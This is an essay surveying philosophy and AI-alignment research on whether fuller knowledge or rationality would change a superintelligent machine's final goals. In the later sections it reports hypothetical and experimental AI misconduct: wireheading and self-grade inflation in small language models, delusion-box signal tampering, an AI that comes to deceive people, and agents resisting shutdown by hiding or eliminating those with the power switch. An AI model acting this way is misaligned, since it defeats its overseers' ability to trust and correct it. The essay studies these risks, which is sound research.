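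If self-understanding is part of action, every agent has at least one aim that it did not choose. That would be only a mild exception to the neutrality premise, because an agent can understand itself while doing terrible things. The paperclip machine can understand itself more easily than a person can, because a single goal explains everything it does, while a person has conflicting loyalties, moods and half-forgotten plans. Velleman thinks that the wish to be intelligible, to oneself and to others, pushes people towards moral ways of living without guaranteeing that they get there. This presumably depends on living among people and having something like human motives to make sense of.

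Sharon Street, whose defence of Future-Tuesday Indifference came up earlier, accepts that valuing has a fixed form but denies that it has any fixed content. Suppose a climber says she has overwhelming reason to reach a summit and knows she can get there only with a rope, but sees no reason at all to use one. Street would say that the climber doesn't really think she has a reason to reach the summit, because valuing an end partly consists in seeing a reason to take the necessary means. This requirement doesn't commit the climber to valuing mountains, people or anything else in particular.

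This leads Street to the uncomfortable conclusion that a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer would have reason to torture them, provided he has no false beliefs and his values are perfectly coherent. A commenter on a 2013 post by the blogger exapologist reports that Street asks readers to set aside some linguistic intuitions when judging the case. She also stresses that this Caligula would be very unlike any real human being, and everyone else would still have excellent reasons to lock him up.

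A Kantian could object that Street relies on the rule about means, which, if Korsgaard is right, requires reasons for ends. But on Street's account, those reasons come from what the agent already values. Her Caligula has such reasons because he values suffering, and a paperclip machine that counted as a valuer would have them in the same way. So a philosopher can be a constitutivist and still accept the possibility version of the neutrality premise.

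### Why be an agent?

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch asks what would follow if the Kantians showed that every agent must aim at constituting itself, or at some other substantial end. He imagines someone who accepts this and doesn't care. If movements without that aim don't count as actions, this person is happy to be a "shmagent", a being that lacks whatever makes something an agent but is otherwise as similar to one as possible. Similarly, the rules of chess give a person a reason to move the bishop diagonally only if the person has a reason to play chess instead of some similar game. Enoch concludes that facts about what action involves cannot be the ultimate source of reasons.

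The usual reply is that people can stop playing chess but cannot stop being agents. Someone who asks "Why should I be an agent?" is looking for a reason and is ready to be guided by it, which is what agents do, so only an agent can ask the question. Korsgaard makes a related point with a thought experiment in which a device in your brain determines everything you think. If you decide to work, the device made you decide that, and if you rebel and go shopping, it made you do that too. Knowing this doesn't help you choose. To do anything, you have to ignore the device and decide as if you were free.

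This shows that people can't step outside agency to judge it, but being unable to stop doing something is not a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every day may have no reason to try to win. Other defenders of constitutivism therefore give up the idea that agents need a reason to be agents. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even without one. Parenthood may be similar, since a man who had no good reason to become a father still has a reason to feed his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that the objection is overrated, and that both sides have misunderstood where the norms of agency get their authority.

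These replies are promising as a defence of the view that agents have certain reasons, but they are less useful for predicting what a machine would do. The reply about inescapability works against a person who sincerely asks for a reason to be an agent, and the paperclip machine does not have to ask. It might say the words, but it would choose them for their effect on paperclip production.

### Defective agents and dangerous machines

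If Korsgaard is right in all of these arguments, the paperclip machine would be irrational or would not be a true agent. It would not follow that no such machine could exist, or that it would be too confused to be dangerous.

Korsgaard's own theory rules out this inference. If a rule can guide agents only when they could break it, then agents could break any moral rule that guides them. She compares the principles of reason with English grammar, which describes what people do insofar as they are speaking English. People who break the rules of grammar still speak, and others often understand them very well. She also says that someone can try to will something and fall short of the standards that define willing, much as a builder can build a house with a leaking roof.

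She also does not think that more knowledge would always repair the defect. In her account, an addict may understand that there is good reason not to take heroin and still be unable to guide himself by that reason, because the defect is in his will rather than his beliefs. A machine might likewise have every true belief, including the belief that it ought to value people, and fail to act on that last belief. This matters for the stability version of the neutrality premise. Constitutivism could show that the machine ought to change its goal, but predicting that the machine would change it requires a further claim about how the machine works.

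Kant allowed for something close to the paperclip machine. In a footnote that Korsgaard quotes, he describes a supremely rational being that adds up the objects of its inclinations and works out how to get them, without ever suspecting that there is a moral law. Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to treat the rule about means as a separate rule that such a being could follow without any other. But she grants that an outside cause, rather than a being's own rational activity, might make its thoughts and movements follow a rational sequence. Such a being would not be acting in her sense, but it could still design, run and defend a factory, because only the sequence matters for those purposes.

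The same gap appears in work on AI design. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, start from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's criticism of machines that optimise fixed objectives. It is hard to state an objective precisely enough to avoid disastrous side effects, which Russell calls the King Midas problem. He would build machines that pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what these are, so that they have an incentive to ask for guidance and let people switch them off. Wright and Sparks think this doesn't go far enough, since people sometimes want bad things. They want machines to judge for themselves which ends are good.

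According to Wright and Sparks, a machine that skilfully does what there is no good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine". They think current methods produce machines that reason only about means, and they recommend a change in design for that reason. The change would be unnecessary if they meant that such a machine could not work. They also doubt that machines will ever have the freedom that Kant thought morality requires. If they are right, Korsgaard's argument would not apply to the paperclip machine, because her argument concerns only beings that can choose the principles they act on.

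## Which desires would survive full information

Facts can change what people want without anyone arguing about what they ought to want. A visitor to a slaughterhouse may stop wanting bacon even if nobody there mentions ethics. If enough facts, properly taken in, would make a machine stop wanting paperclips in the same way, people might be safe from it even if there are no moral truths and no ends that every agent must have.

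### Brandt's test

The philosopher Richard Brandt built a theory of value on this idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He proposed replacing "good" with "rationally desired", and calling a desire rational if it would survive a procedure he named cognitive psychotherapy. In this procedure, a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, calls the name misleading, because Brandt borrowed only the parts of real therapies that confront people with facts and logic. Brandt left out the therapist's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificial relaxation, since any of these could bring in someone else's values.

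Brandt was interested in desires that persist when a person stops thinking about consequences. These are close to final goals, so if facts alone could remove them, the stability version of the neutrality premise would be hard to defend.

Brandt uses the psychology of conditioning to explain how facts could do this. People come to like things that regularly accompany something pleasant, and they can unlearn the liking. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, describes the ways Brandt had in mind. A person can pair the thing with something unpleasant, or experience it without its pleasant accompaniment until it stops attracting them. Most importantly for Brandt, they can remind themselves how it differs from similar things they have confused it with. Someone who fears all dogs because one bit them might lose the fear by noticing how different most dogs are from that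 one.

In one of Piper's examples, a person wants to become a stockbroker because she thinks it will satisfy her parents' wish for her to be financially secure for life. She then discovers that they care more about her happiness. If she wanted the career only to please them, this discovery will end her desire for it but leave her final goal unchanged.

Suppose instead that her parents have smiled at every mention of the stock exchange since she was ten, and she now wants the career for its own sake. The conversation may make no difference. Brandt's procedure would have her repeatedly picture the work in detail while remembering that her parents would be just as pleased if she taught chemistry. She would gradually stop associating trading shares with their approval, and the career would lose some of its appeal.

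A toy model shows what this depends on. If each session removes a fraction $k$ of whatever desire is left, then after $n$ sessions its strength is

$$D_n = D_0(1-k)^n.$$

With $k = 0.1$, only 12% of her desire remains after 20 sessions. If her brother has the same desire and learns the same facts, but his $k$ is zero, his desire will be as strong after a million sessions as it was at the start. The facts about their parents and the stock exchange don't determine $k$, which depends on how each of them learns. In Yudkowsky's construction of a paperclip machine, learning improves the machine's predictions but doesn't change its ranking of outcomes, so $k$ is zero for its final goal.

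Brandt accepted that some desires that people learn early and firmly will resist any amount of information, and that by his definition these are rational. Sennett finds this absurd because it means that an alcoholic who can't stop drinking even after losing his job, his family and his friends has a rational desire to drink. Sennett suggests it might be better to call a desire rational only if the procedure would create or strengthen it, and non-rational if the procedure would have no effect. The paperclip goal would then be non-rational, which seems a fairer description but doesn't make the machine less dangerous.

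The test may also remove too much. Brandt worried that a person's liking for Christmas carols, or affection for their mother, might partly fade if they kept recalling how the carols or the mother differ from the early comforts that made them attractive. Piper thinks that on this account almost every learned desire could count as irrational. She also doubts that reflection always weakens a desire. Someone who wants to be rich because of a poor childhood might think about that childhood, feel proud of having escaped it, and want money even more. She thinks Brandt has described a way to tell psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, and has confused conditioning with reasoning.

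In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter thinks that if you learn you want to dance like a chicken because a hypnotist at a party gave you the desire, it becomes less rational for you to keep it, whether or not the urge fades. On his account, the discovery counts against the desire by making it hard to explain how the desire could be fitting, or roughly correct. Learning the cause of a headache can't count against the headache in this way, because headaches are neither correct nor incorrect.

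A paperclip machine could know exactly which engineers gave it its goal and why. If Hume was right that passions can't be true or false, the goal may be more like the headache. If he was wrong, the machine might have reason to give the goal up, but Schechter's argument is about what it is rational to keep, not what the machine would do.

### An adviser who knows everything

Other philosophers have tried to improve on Brandt by asking for advice from an imaginary, better-informed self. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and never makes a mistake about how to get what he wants. Asked what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place,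 Lonnie-Plus would choose clear liquids. Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, such as his dehydration, and not because Lonnie-Plus would want them. Those same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would want them.

Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed Lonnie, gives Lonnie useful advice because both want Lonnie to feel better. A fully informed paperclip machine advising its ignorant earlier self would likewise recommend ways to make more paperclips, such as buying cheaper wire. This fits Railton's view that what an agent has reason to do depends on its ends. He discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who fully understands that his behaviour is unjust and can tell just institutions from unjust ones, but asks why that should matter to him.

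David Lewis, who used decision theory to defend Hume, also proposed a theory of this general kind. In *Dispositional theories of value*, he suggests that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, by which he means imagining it as fully as possible. He saw that this definition leaves open who "we" are. If "we" means human beings, the theory doesn't predict what machines would value. If "we" includes the paperclip machine, human welfare is a value only if the machine would also come to value it, and whether it would is the point in dispute.

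All these theories need an account of ideal contact with the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objected that a person can represent the same facts in many ways, with different effects on what they want, and that nothing makes one of these ways ideal. Accurate photographs of an operation might put a patient off it, while an equally accurate table of survival rates would make the patient eager to have it. The photographs are more vivid, but "vivid" partly means having a stronger effect on people, so a theory that treats them as ideal for that reason has built in a human reaction. A machine might respond no more strongly to the photographs than to the table.

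One adviser might also be unable to know enough to compare two lives, since this seems to require knowing what each is like for the person living it. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no adviser could manage this for very different lives. If the adviser lived them one after another, its memories of the earlier lives would change its experience of the later ones. A former film star, for example, can't find out what village life is like for someone who has never left the village. If the adviser forgot each life before starting the next, it might reach conflicting verdicts at different times, with no obvious way to choose between them. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post on Sobel's paper, replies that he demands a judge who never makes mistakes, and that no ethical system could meet this standard.

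Connie Rosati makes a similar objection, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review of her paper. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing what kind of person to be. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show that such an adviser is impossible, and that a theory could require only as much information as the person can take in.

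A superintelligence might have fewer of these limits than a person does, since it could store far more memories and perhaps simulate many lives at once. Rosati's other objection is more important for the paperclip machine. To understand how much a tactless woman hurts her friends, her adviser needs empathy. If the woman has none, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate would order it.

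Suppose engineers gave the paperclip machine all the information there is about people, and had to add a capacity for empathy so that it could take the information in. If the machine then stopped wanting to kill anyone, that capacity, rather than the information, might be the cause. Railton acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote, saying that giving a person the necessary knowledge and abilities may disturb the desires one hoped to measure.

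### The truth about personal identity

Some philosophers argue that a particular truth weakens a particular desire. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that most people falsely believe their continued existence is a deep fact, separate from facts about their brains, bodies and experiences, and that this belief supports the special concern they feel for their own future.

Much of Parfit's case rests on an imaginary operation. Surgeons move each half of your brain into a different body, and two people wake up with your character and what seem to be your memories. If only one half had survived the operation, you would have survived as that person. You can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be you. It follows that you no longer exist. Yet your relation to each of them includes everything it would have included if the other half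 had been lost, so the outcome can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connection, such as shared memories, intentions and character, rather than identity, and that this connection comes in degrees.

Believing this changed how he felt. He had seen his life as a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and now the walls seemed to disappear. He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people.

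But Parfit did not think that everyone who holds this belief must change in this way. He thought a person could defend either the extreme claim that, without a deep fact, nobody has any reason for special concern about their own future, or the moderate claim that psychological connections supply such a reason. The philosopher Mark Johnston has argued that ordinary self-concern never depended on believing in a deep fact, so it can survive the discovery that there isn't one. A father who came to agree with Parfit would presumably go on saving for his daughter's education, even though he would believe that only memories and character connect her to the person she will become.

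Parfit's argument has even less effect on a paperclip machine, which wants to survive only so that it can make paperclips. If the machine accepted the argument in *Reasons and Persons*, it might conclude that a copy of itself would do the job equally well, which could make the machine harder to stop. The argument would be a bigger challenge to a machine that valued its own survival as an end.

Parfit noticed that the Buddha had taught something similar. The best-known Buddhist argument from this view to concern for others is in the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, by the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva. He asks why someone who ignores other people's pain because it doesn't hurt him should protect himself from future pain, which doesn't hurt him now either. Śāntideva rejects the reply that the future pain will be the person's own, because he thinks a stream of consciousness and a body, like a queue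 and an army, are just convenient names for many separate things. He concludes that pain has no owner, so whoever has reason to prevent any of it has reason to prevent all of it.

This is an argument from consistency, and a person could also become consistent by ceasing to care about their own future pain. Śāntideva therefore needs the further premise that pain is worth preventing, which he supports only by saying that nobody disputes it. Perhaps no human does, but the paperclip machine could remain indifferent to pain without disputing the premise or making any mistake about selves.

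The evidence on how these beliefs affect people is mixed. Daniel Bartels, Trevor Kvaran and Shaun Nichols reported in *Selfless Giving* (2013) that people who expected to change more over time gave more to others, including when the researchers had prompted that expectation. But Nichols, Nina Strohminger and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Death and the Self* (2018), which compared Hindus, Westerners and several groups of Buddhists. Tibetan monastics denied especially strongly that the self continues over time, yet they feared death more than any other group and were the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer.

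A Buddhist could reply that the monastics had accepted the doctrine without absorbing it, since many traditions teach that understanding the self takes long meditation as well as study. If so, the change in concern depends on training a human mind, and a machine that had only learned the doctrine would not necessarily undergo that change.

### Feeling what others feel

David Pearce, a philosopher who advocates using biotechnology to abolish suffering, holds that fully knowing what suffering is like includes being motivated to stop it. Wanting agony to end is part of what agony is like, so someone in agony doesn't need to look for a separate reason to end it. He argues that a mind that fully represented another creature's agony would also have to represent this desire, and so would be moved to prevent the agony. He compares such a mind to people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch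 on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. On his view, indifference to suffering is a kind of ignorance, so a paperclip machine that tortured people would not know everything.

If knowing what agony is like requires having felt it, Pearce is right that a machine without feelings can't have ideal knowledge, however well it predicts screams, wounds and votes for better hospitals. But it needs only those predictions to defeat people. Pearce also doubts that ordinary digital computers could ever be conscious subjects, so his argument gives no reason to think that the machines most people worry about would be safe.

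If a machine could feel and reproduced a victim's agony inside itself, it would want that feeling to stop, and the easiest way might be to stop representing the victim. People do something similar when they cover their eyes during a film. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people who were mainly distressed by a stranger's suffering tended to leave if leaving was easy, whereas those who felt sympathy tended to help even when they could easily leave. The distressed people were not obviously less well informed than the sympathetic ones.

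Pearce can answer that turning away makes the representation incomplete, and that a mind with full knowledge would represent everyone's experiences without favouring its own. Sobel's and Rosati's doubts apply here too, because one mind would have to contain the victim's terror and the torturer's enjoyment together, each as it feels to someone unaware of the other. Even if it could, it would need some way to weigh them. If "full knowledge" includes giving everyone's suffering equal weight, Pearce has put a final goal into the definition. *Against utilitarianism* discusses a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa, who finds it hard to see how knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense".

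The motive Pearce describes might not save people in any case. A machine that wanted only to prevent suffering could cure people or kill them painlessly, and the claim about agony gives it no reason to prefer curing them.

### Different ways of reflecting

People often change their values by comparing cases and revising judgements that conflict, but rarely because of one fact or one vivid experience. Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, argues that people extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations in this way, and that how they do it may be partly peculiar to humans. His example is deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Two thinkers might know the same facts about pigs and start from similar values, but reach different answers because they refine those values differently.

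If so, even complete information doesn't determine where reflection will end. Carlsmith allows that there may be an objectively correct way to do this kind of philosophy, but he thinks teaching it to an AI could be more like raising someone in a particular culture than like teaching mathematics. He expects advanced AIs to be able to reason about ethics in ways people would endorse, and thinks the main difficulty is getting them to reason that way when they make their own decisions. A superintelligence could therefore correctly predict that thoughtful people in its position would lose interest in paperclips, but keep making paperclips itself.

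Reflection could also remove goals that people want an AI to have. In a footnote, Carlsmith imagines an AI that starts out committed to honesty, decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or that other things matter more, and begins to deceive people.

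## Goals that rest on false beliefs or conflict with knowing the truth

Some facts seem to make a goal undefined, even though two people can know the same facts about pigs and still disagree about experimenting on them. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) imagines programmers who tell an AI to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it promotes compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that there are no souls. Tegmark thinks any goal based on people's current picture of the world might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

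If he is right, knowledge can defeat a goal even when morality is not involved. But this can happen in several ways, and in most of them the machine changes its behavior while keeping the same final goal.

### When the thing valued does not exist

Suppose a machine puts a value of 1 on every living person who has a soul. The only other thing it values is a paperclip project, which is also worth 1 but would destroy a village of 1,000 people. The machine thinks that either everyone has a soul or nobody does. If it assigns a probability of $p$ to everyone having a soul, sparing the village has an expected value of $1000p$, while the project has a value of 1.

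When the machine's probability $p$ that people have souls is 0.5, sparing the village has an expected value of 500, against 1 for destroying it, so the machine spares it. The machine then studies neuroscience and lowers $p$ to 0.0005. Sparing the village is now worth only 0.5, so the machine destroys it. Its choice switches at $p = 0.001$, but its utility function doesn't change. It still values a person with a soul at 1, and good evidence for souls would make it protect people again. In this case, learning the truth makes the machine more dangerous without changing its goals.

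Without the paperclip project, the machine would go on protecting the village at $p = 0.0005$, because 0.5 is better than nothing. It would do the same if $p$ were one in a billion. A machine with no other goal might therefore devote all its resources to the tiny chance that souls exist, perhaps by building detectors for them. Its options are all equal, leaving it no reason to choose one over another, only if the probability is exactly zero, as with the apples that must be both even and odd in number.

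*The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) makes the stronger claim that a mind whose utility function does not fit the physics of our universe will fail to process information in any meaningful way and will certainly not achieve its aims. The soul machine will indeed not achieve its aims, but it is doubtful that it fails to process information, because it lost its belief in souls by being good at neuroscience.

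### When the concept comes apart

Often the new picture of the world does contain something like the thing valued, but in different terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc 2011) discusses a machine that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer tell from its goal which states of the world are better. An agent's model of what exists is called its ontology, and de Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

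His solution is to translate the goal. The machine builds a map $\phi$ from each state $s$ of the new model to the old states $r$ that it most resembles, with probabilities where the match is uncertain. It then gives each new state the average value of its old counterparts:

$$U'(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U(r).$$

To find a good map, the method looks for translations that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. If the machine translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the answer back, the result should be close to the new model's own prediction. In de Blanc's notation, $\phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi$ should approximate $T_1^x$, where $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are the old and new models' predictions for action $x$. The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree on what the machine's sensors will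 show. A computer then adjusts both translations to minimize the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on a robot that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column is for an invented second robot, which valued the old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

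| New square | Matching old square | Value to de Blanc's robot | Value to the second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

De Blanc's robot still wants to stand at the right end, which seems correct. The result is worse for the second robot, which gains a whole point from its first step to the right but only half a point from its second. If it cared about distance, evenly spaced values would suit it better, but the old numbers don't determine whether these should run from 0 to 3 or from 0 to 4.

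Even the first robot's goal was ambiguous. The corridor is longer than the robot thought, so de Blanc allows, while "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one square short of the right end. In the old model, the right end and the square three steps from the left end were the same place, so the robot's utility function did not specify which one to aim for. The map favours the right end partly because the robot's sensors detect it.

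A method that matches predictions also works poorly for goals that depend on distinctions that don't affect predictions. Suppose a machine values a saint's bone but not a perfect copy of it, and neither of its models distinguishes the two. A map that swaps the bone and the copy will then score as well as one that doesn't, so the machine could end up valuing the copy instead.

De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and requires too much computation for large models. The search also produced several maps, depending on where it started. Two machines with the same goal could therefore make the same discovery and end up with different goals. Unlike the soul machine, they would have new utility functions, because the old one did not apply to the new states.

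A machine that could not abandon its old model would avoid the crisis but might behave very strangely. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine whose goal is to make diamonds and which can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When it finds evidence of quantum physics, its simplest available explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the machine's camera shows. The machine then tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains this computer. Its goal has not changed, but its effect on our universe would be hard to predict.

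### Keeping a goal through a change of concepts

Yudkowsky thinks an agent should by default keep caring about what it cared about before. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, he imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could decide that real warmth doesn't exist, and despair. Or they could conclude that warmth was always the motion of particles, and value that motion as they had valued warmth. Yudkowsky recommends the second response but accepts that both are consistent. An agent that had lost all interest in warmth would have no reason of its own to want that interest back.

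Sometimes a false theory has shaped the goal. Suppose these people had come to believe that what they valued was caloric, the fluid scientists once thought heat consisted of. Yudkowsky thinks they could go back to the feelings about warmth they had before the false theory and attach those to the new theory of heat, rather than value electricity because it is the nearest thing to caloric. Similarly, someone who thought goodness was whatever God commands, and then stopped believing in God, could return to the moral feelings behind that theory.

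It is unclear how far back to trace a value when checking for factual mistakes. Belief in universal rights may come partly from the belief that God created all souls equal, and a person who discarded every value with a factual mistake in its history might discard those rights too. The soul machine would be much safer if it treated its concern for souls as a mistaken description of concern for people. But it would do that only if it had an underlying concern for people, or a rule requiring it to look for one.

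These are recommendations about what to value, and an engineer would still have to get a machine to follow them. Arbital suggests that a machine could recognise diamond by its structure, as small things that each bond to four others of the same kind, or as whatever causes the pictures its programmers have labelled "diamond". It could also ask the programmers about doubtful cases. But if it defined programmers as things made of atoms and then stopped believing in atoms, it might no longer be able to identify them.

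A commenter on the entry thinks that much of the difficulty comes from supposing that engineers would write the goal by hand in terms of a fixed model. A machine that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same ability to recognise one under a new theory of physics. This is a good reply for ordinary objects, and some mathematics supports it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may use different concepts to do so. They ask when Alice can be sure that her concept is recoverable from Bob's, and find that it must meet two conditions:

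- *Redundancy*: either part of the world is enough by itself to work out the concept's value. Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle may reveal the bicycle's colour.
- *Mediation*: once that value is known, neither part gives any further information about the other. If someone rolls a biased die many times, the rolls are independent once you know the bias.

In a gas at equilibrium, temperature meets both conditions. Every large enough chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one chunk's molecules by examining another chunk. De Blanc's machine could therefore recover the temperature from any quantum model that explained how the chunks are related and made the same predictions about them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that these are the most general conditions that guarantee a translation, and that approximate versions guarantee an approximate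 translation. However, concepts that meet these conditions do not always exist. The theorem also shows only that the new model contains the information, and a machine would still need a reason to attach its old goal to that information.

### When the goal is opposed to knowledge

Some goals are impossible to achieve while knowing the truth. One example is Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid. Another would be a machine whose final goal is to believe that the Earth is flat. When it learns that the Earth is round, the machine still wants to believe the Earth is flat, so it tries to change its belief, perhaps by deleting what it knows about astronomy and destroying its telescopes.

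An agent that knew everything could have the goal of believing something false, but only while failing to achieve it. This does limit how well such a goal can be combined with ideal knowledge, but the limit offers people little protection. Before deceiving itself, the machine would have a reason to make sure that nobody could later correct it. The limit also doesn't apply to goals about other people's beliefs. A machine that wanted every living person to believe that the Earth is flat could know that the Earth is round, and might kill everyone who disagreed.

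A goal can also work against knowledge even when it doesn't refer to knowledge. For example, a machine whose goal is to predict its next observation correctly, as a scientist might try to do, could succeed by arranging never to observe anything surprising.

### When the goal concerns a signal

A goal defined in terms of what the machine observes would still make sense after new discoveries in physics. A reward signal of 1, for example, is still 1 whatever anyone learns about atoms. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory. People care about what the machine does to the world, but the machine might manipulate the signal instead.

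In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this possibility with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between an agent and the rest of the world. At each step the agent acts on the world and can also reprogram the box, which alters what the agent observes. They ask which of four highly idealised agents would use the box.

| Agent | What it seeks | Does it use the box? |
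|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Yes, to fix the signal at its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching its goal, as soon as possible | Yes, if faking them is quicker |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Evidence that rules out theories about its environment | Not consistently |

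The knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box because observations it has written for itself tell it nothing about the world outside. The reward-seeking agent doesn't even have to be sure that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Rewards range from 0 to 1. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that the agent would earn the maximum if there were no box. It will therefore use the box once

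$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, a probability just above two thirds is enough.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an agent that manipulates its own measure of success hasn't dropped its original goal for an easier one. This behavior is called wireheading, after experiments in which rats stimulated electrodes in their brains instead of looking for food. Suppose an AI seems to want X, and a part of its memory called a "utilometer" records how much X there is. The AI discovers that it can change the number directly. If it really wanted X, it would see that changing the number doesn't produce any. So if it changes the number anyway, its goal was a high number all along, and people were wrong to think it wanted X.

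The same reply works against an analogy that Tegmark uses. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, and people who understand this still use contraceptives. He thinks an AI might likewise come to understand the goal its programmers gave it, find it banal and subvert it. But as Tegmark says, people are loyal only to the emotional preferences that evolution gave them. A couple who use contraceptives never had a final goal of having as many descendants as possible, so they aren't giving one up.

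Taken too far, this reply would imply that no agent can ever change its goal, since people could always say afterwards that they had misidentified the original one. Transitivity similarly becomes an empty requirement if an agent can redescribe its options without limit. Avoiding this problem requires evidence about the goal other than the tampering, such as what the machine does when it must give something up to tamper. The reply also assumes that an agent judges the future by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes "hedonistic" agents, which judge each future step by the utility function they will have at that step. Such an agent could do well by adopting a utility function that is very easy to satisfy.

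Experiments have produced simple forms of wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models on three tasks and in some runs used each model's grade for its own work as its reward. In those runs, Llama-3.1-8B's reward for writing one-sentence summaries of news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 with an outside grader. When a model's grade for itself didn't affect its reward, it still overrated its summaries, but by less. The other model, Mistral-7B, learned to get 75% of its arithmetic right while also inflating its grades.

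The training rewarded high grades, and these models became more likely to give them. They did not learn a fact and then abandon an earlier goal. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) complicates the idea that a wireheading agent is simply pursuing its real goal. In its experiments, agents could relieve an internal need signal that provided a strictly limited amount of reward. They did so and left the task unsolved, even though solving it was the best policy in every setting that the researchers checked. A perfect maximiser would have solved the task, so these agents had also learned badly. A modest penalty for resetting the signal was enough to get them to do the task again.

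An agent that cares only about a signal, and can reward itself, might still be dangerous because it could have reason to stop people from switching it off. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can alter the agent's program. They argue that under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like one that cares only about survival, because once it controls its reward, the only remaining threat is losing its program. They suggest that agents using the box might seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and people with access to a power switch could be such a threat.

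Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes to prevent self-delusion by having the agent infer a model of the world from its experience and then calculate utility from that model, so that it would gain nothing by faking its observations. However, designers would have to describe what they wanted in terms that the agent could match to structures in its model, and a new model might not contain those structures. Goals about the world are therefore vulnerable to ontological crises. Giving the agent a goal about a signal avoids this problem but gives the agent a reason to tamper with the signal.

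### When the goal refers to something unknown

Suppose a machine's final goal is to carry out the instructions in a sealed letter. It thinks the letter is equally likely to call for trees or paperclips, so it buys land that would suit either a forest or a factory. Then it opens the letter and reads "paperclips". Its final goal is still to carry out the letter's instructions, although someone watching might think it had acquired a new one.

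Miller and colleagues make the same point about an AI whose goal depends on whether a mathematical conjecture is true. Proving the conjecture doesn't require the AI to change its utility function. At most, it might save memory by deleting the part that no longer matters.

"Do whatever is good" could be a goal of this kind. If there are moral truths and the machine can discover them, it will act on them, and its behaviour might change completely as it learns. Many people want to live well or do the right thing without knowing exactly what that involves, which may be part of why learning so often seems to change what people ultimately want. But a machine would follow moral truth only if its final goal already referred to it, and the paperclip machine's goal does not. If there are no moral truths, a machine that wanted whatever is good would be in the same position as the one that valued souls.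 If "good" turned out to cover several different things, the machine would face an ontological crisis instead.

A fixed goal can refer to human values that change, which is different from a goal that itself changes as those values do. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that people would regard it as a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by values that humanity had outgrown. It proposes an agent that redefines its utility function at regular intervals, whether or not the current function favours doing so. That agent's goal changes because its designers built in the updates, and without them, learning more would not change a machine's goal in this way.

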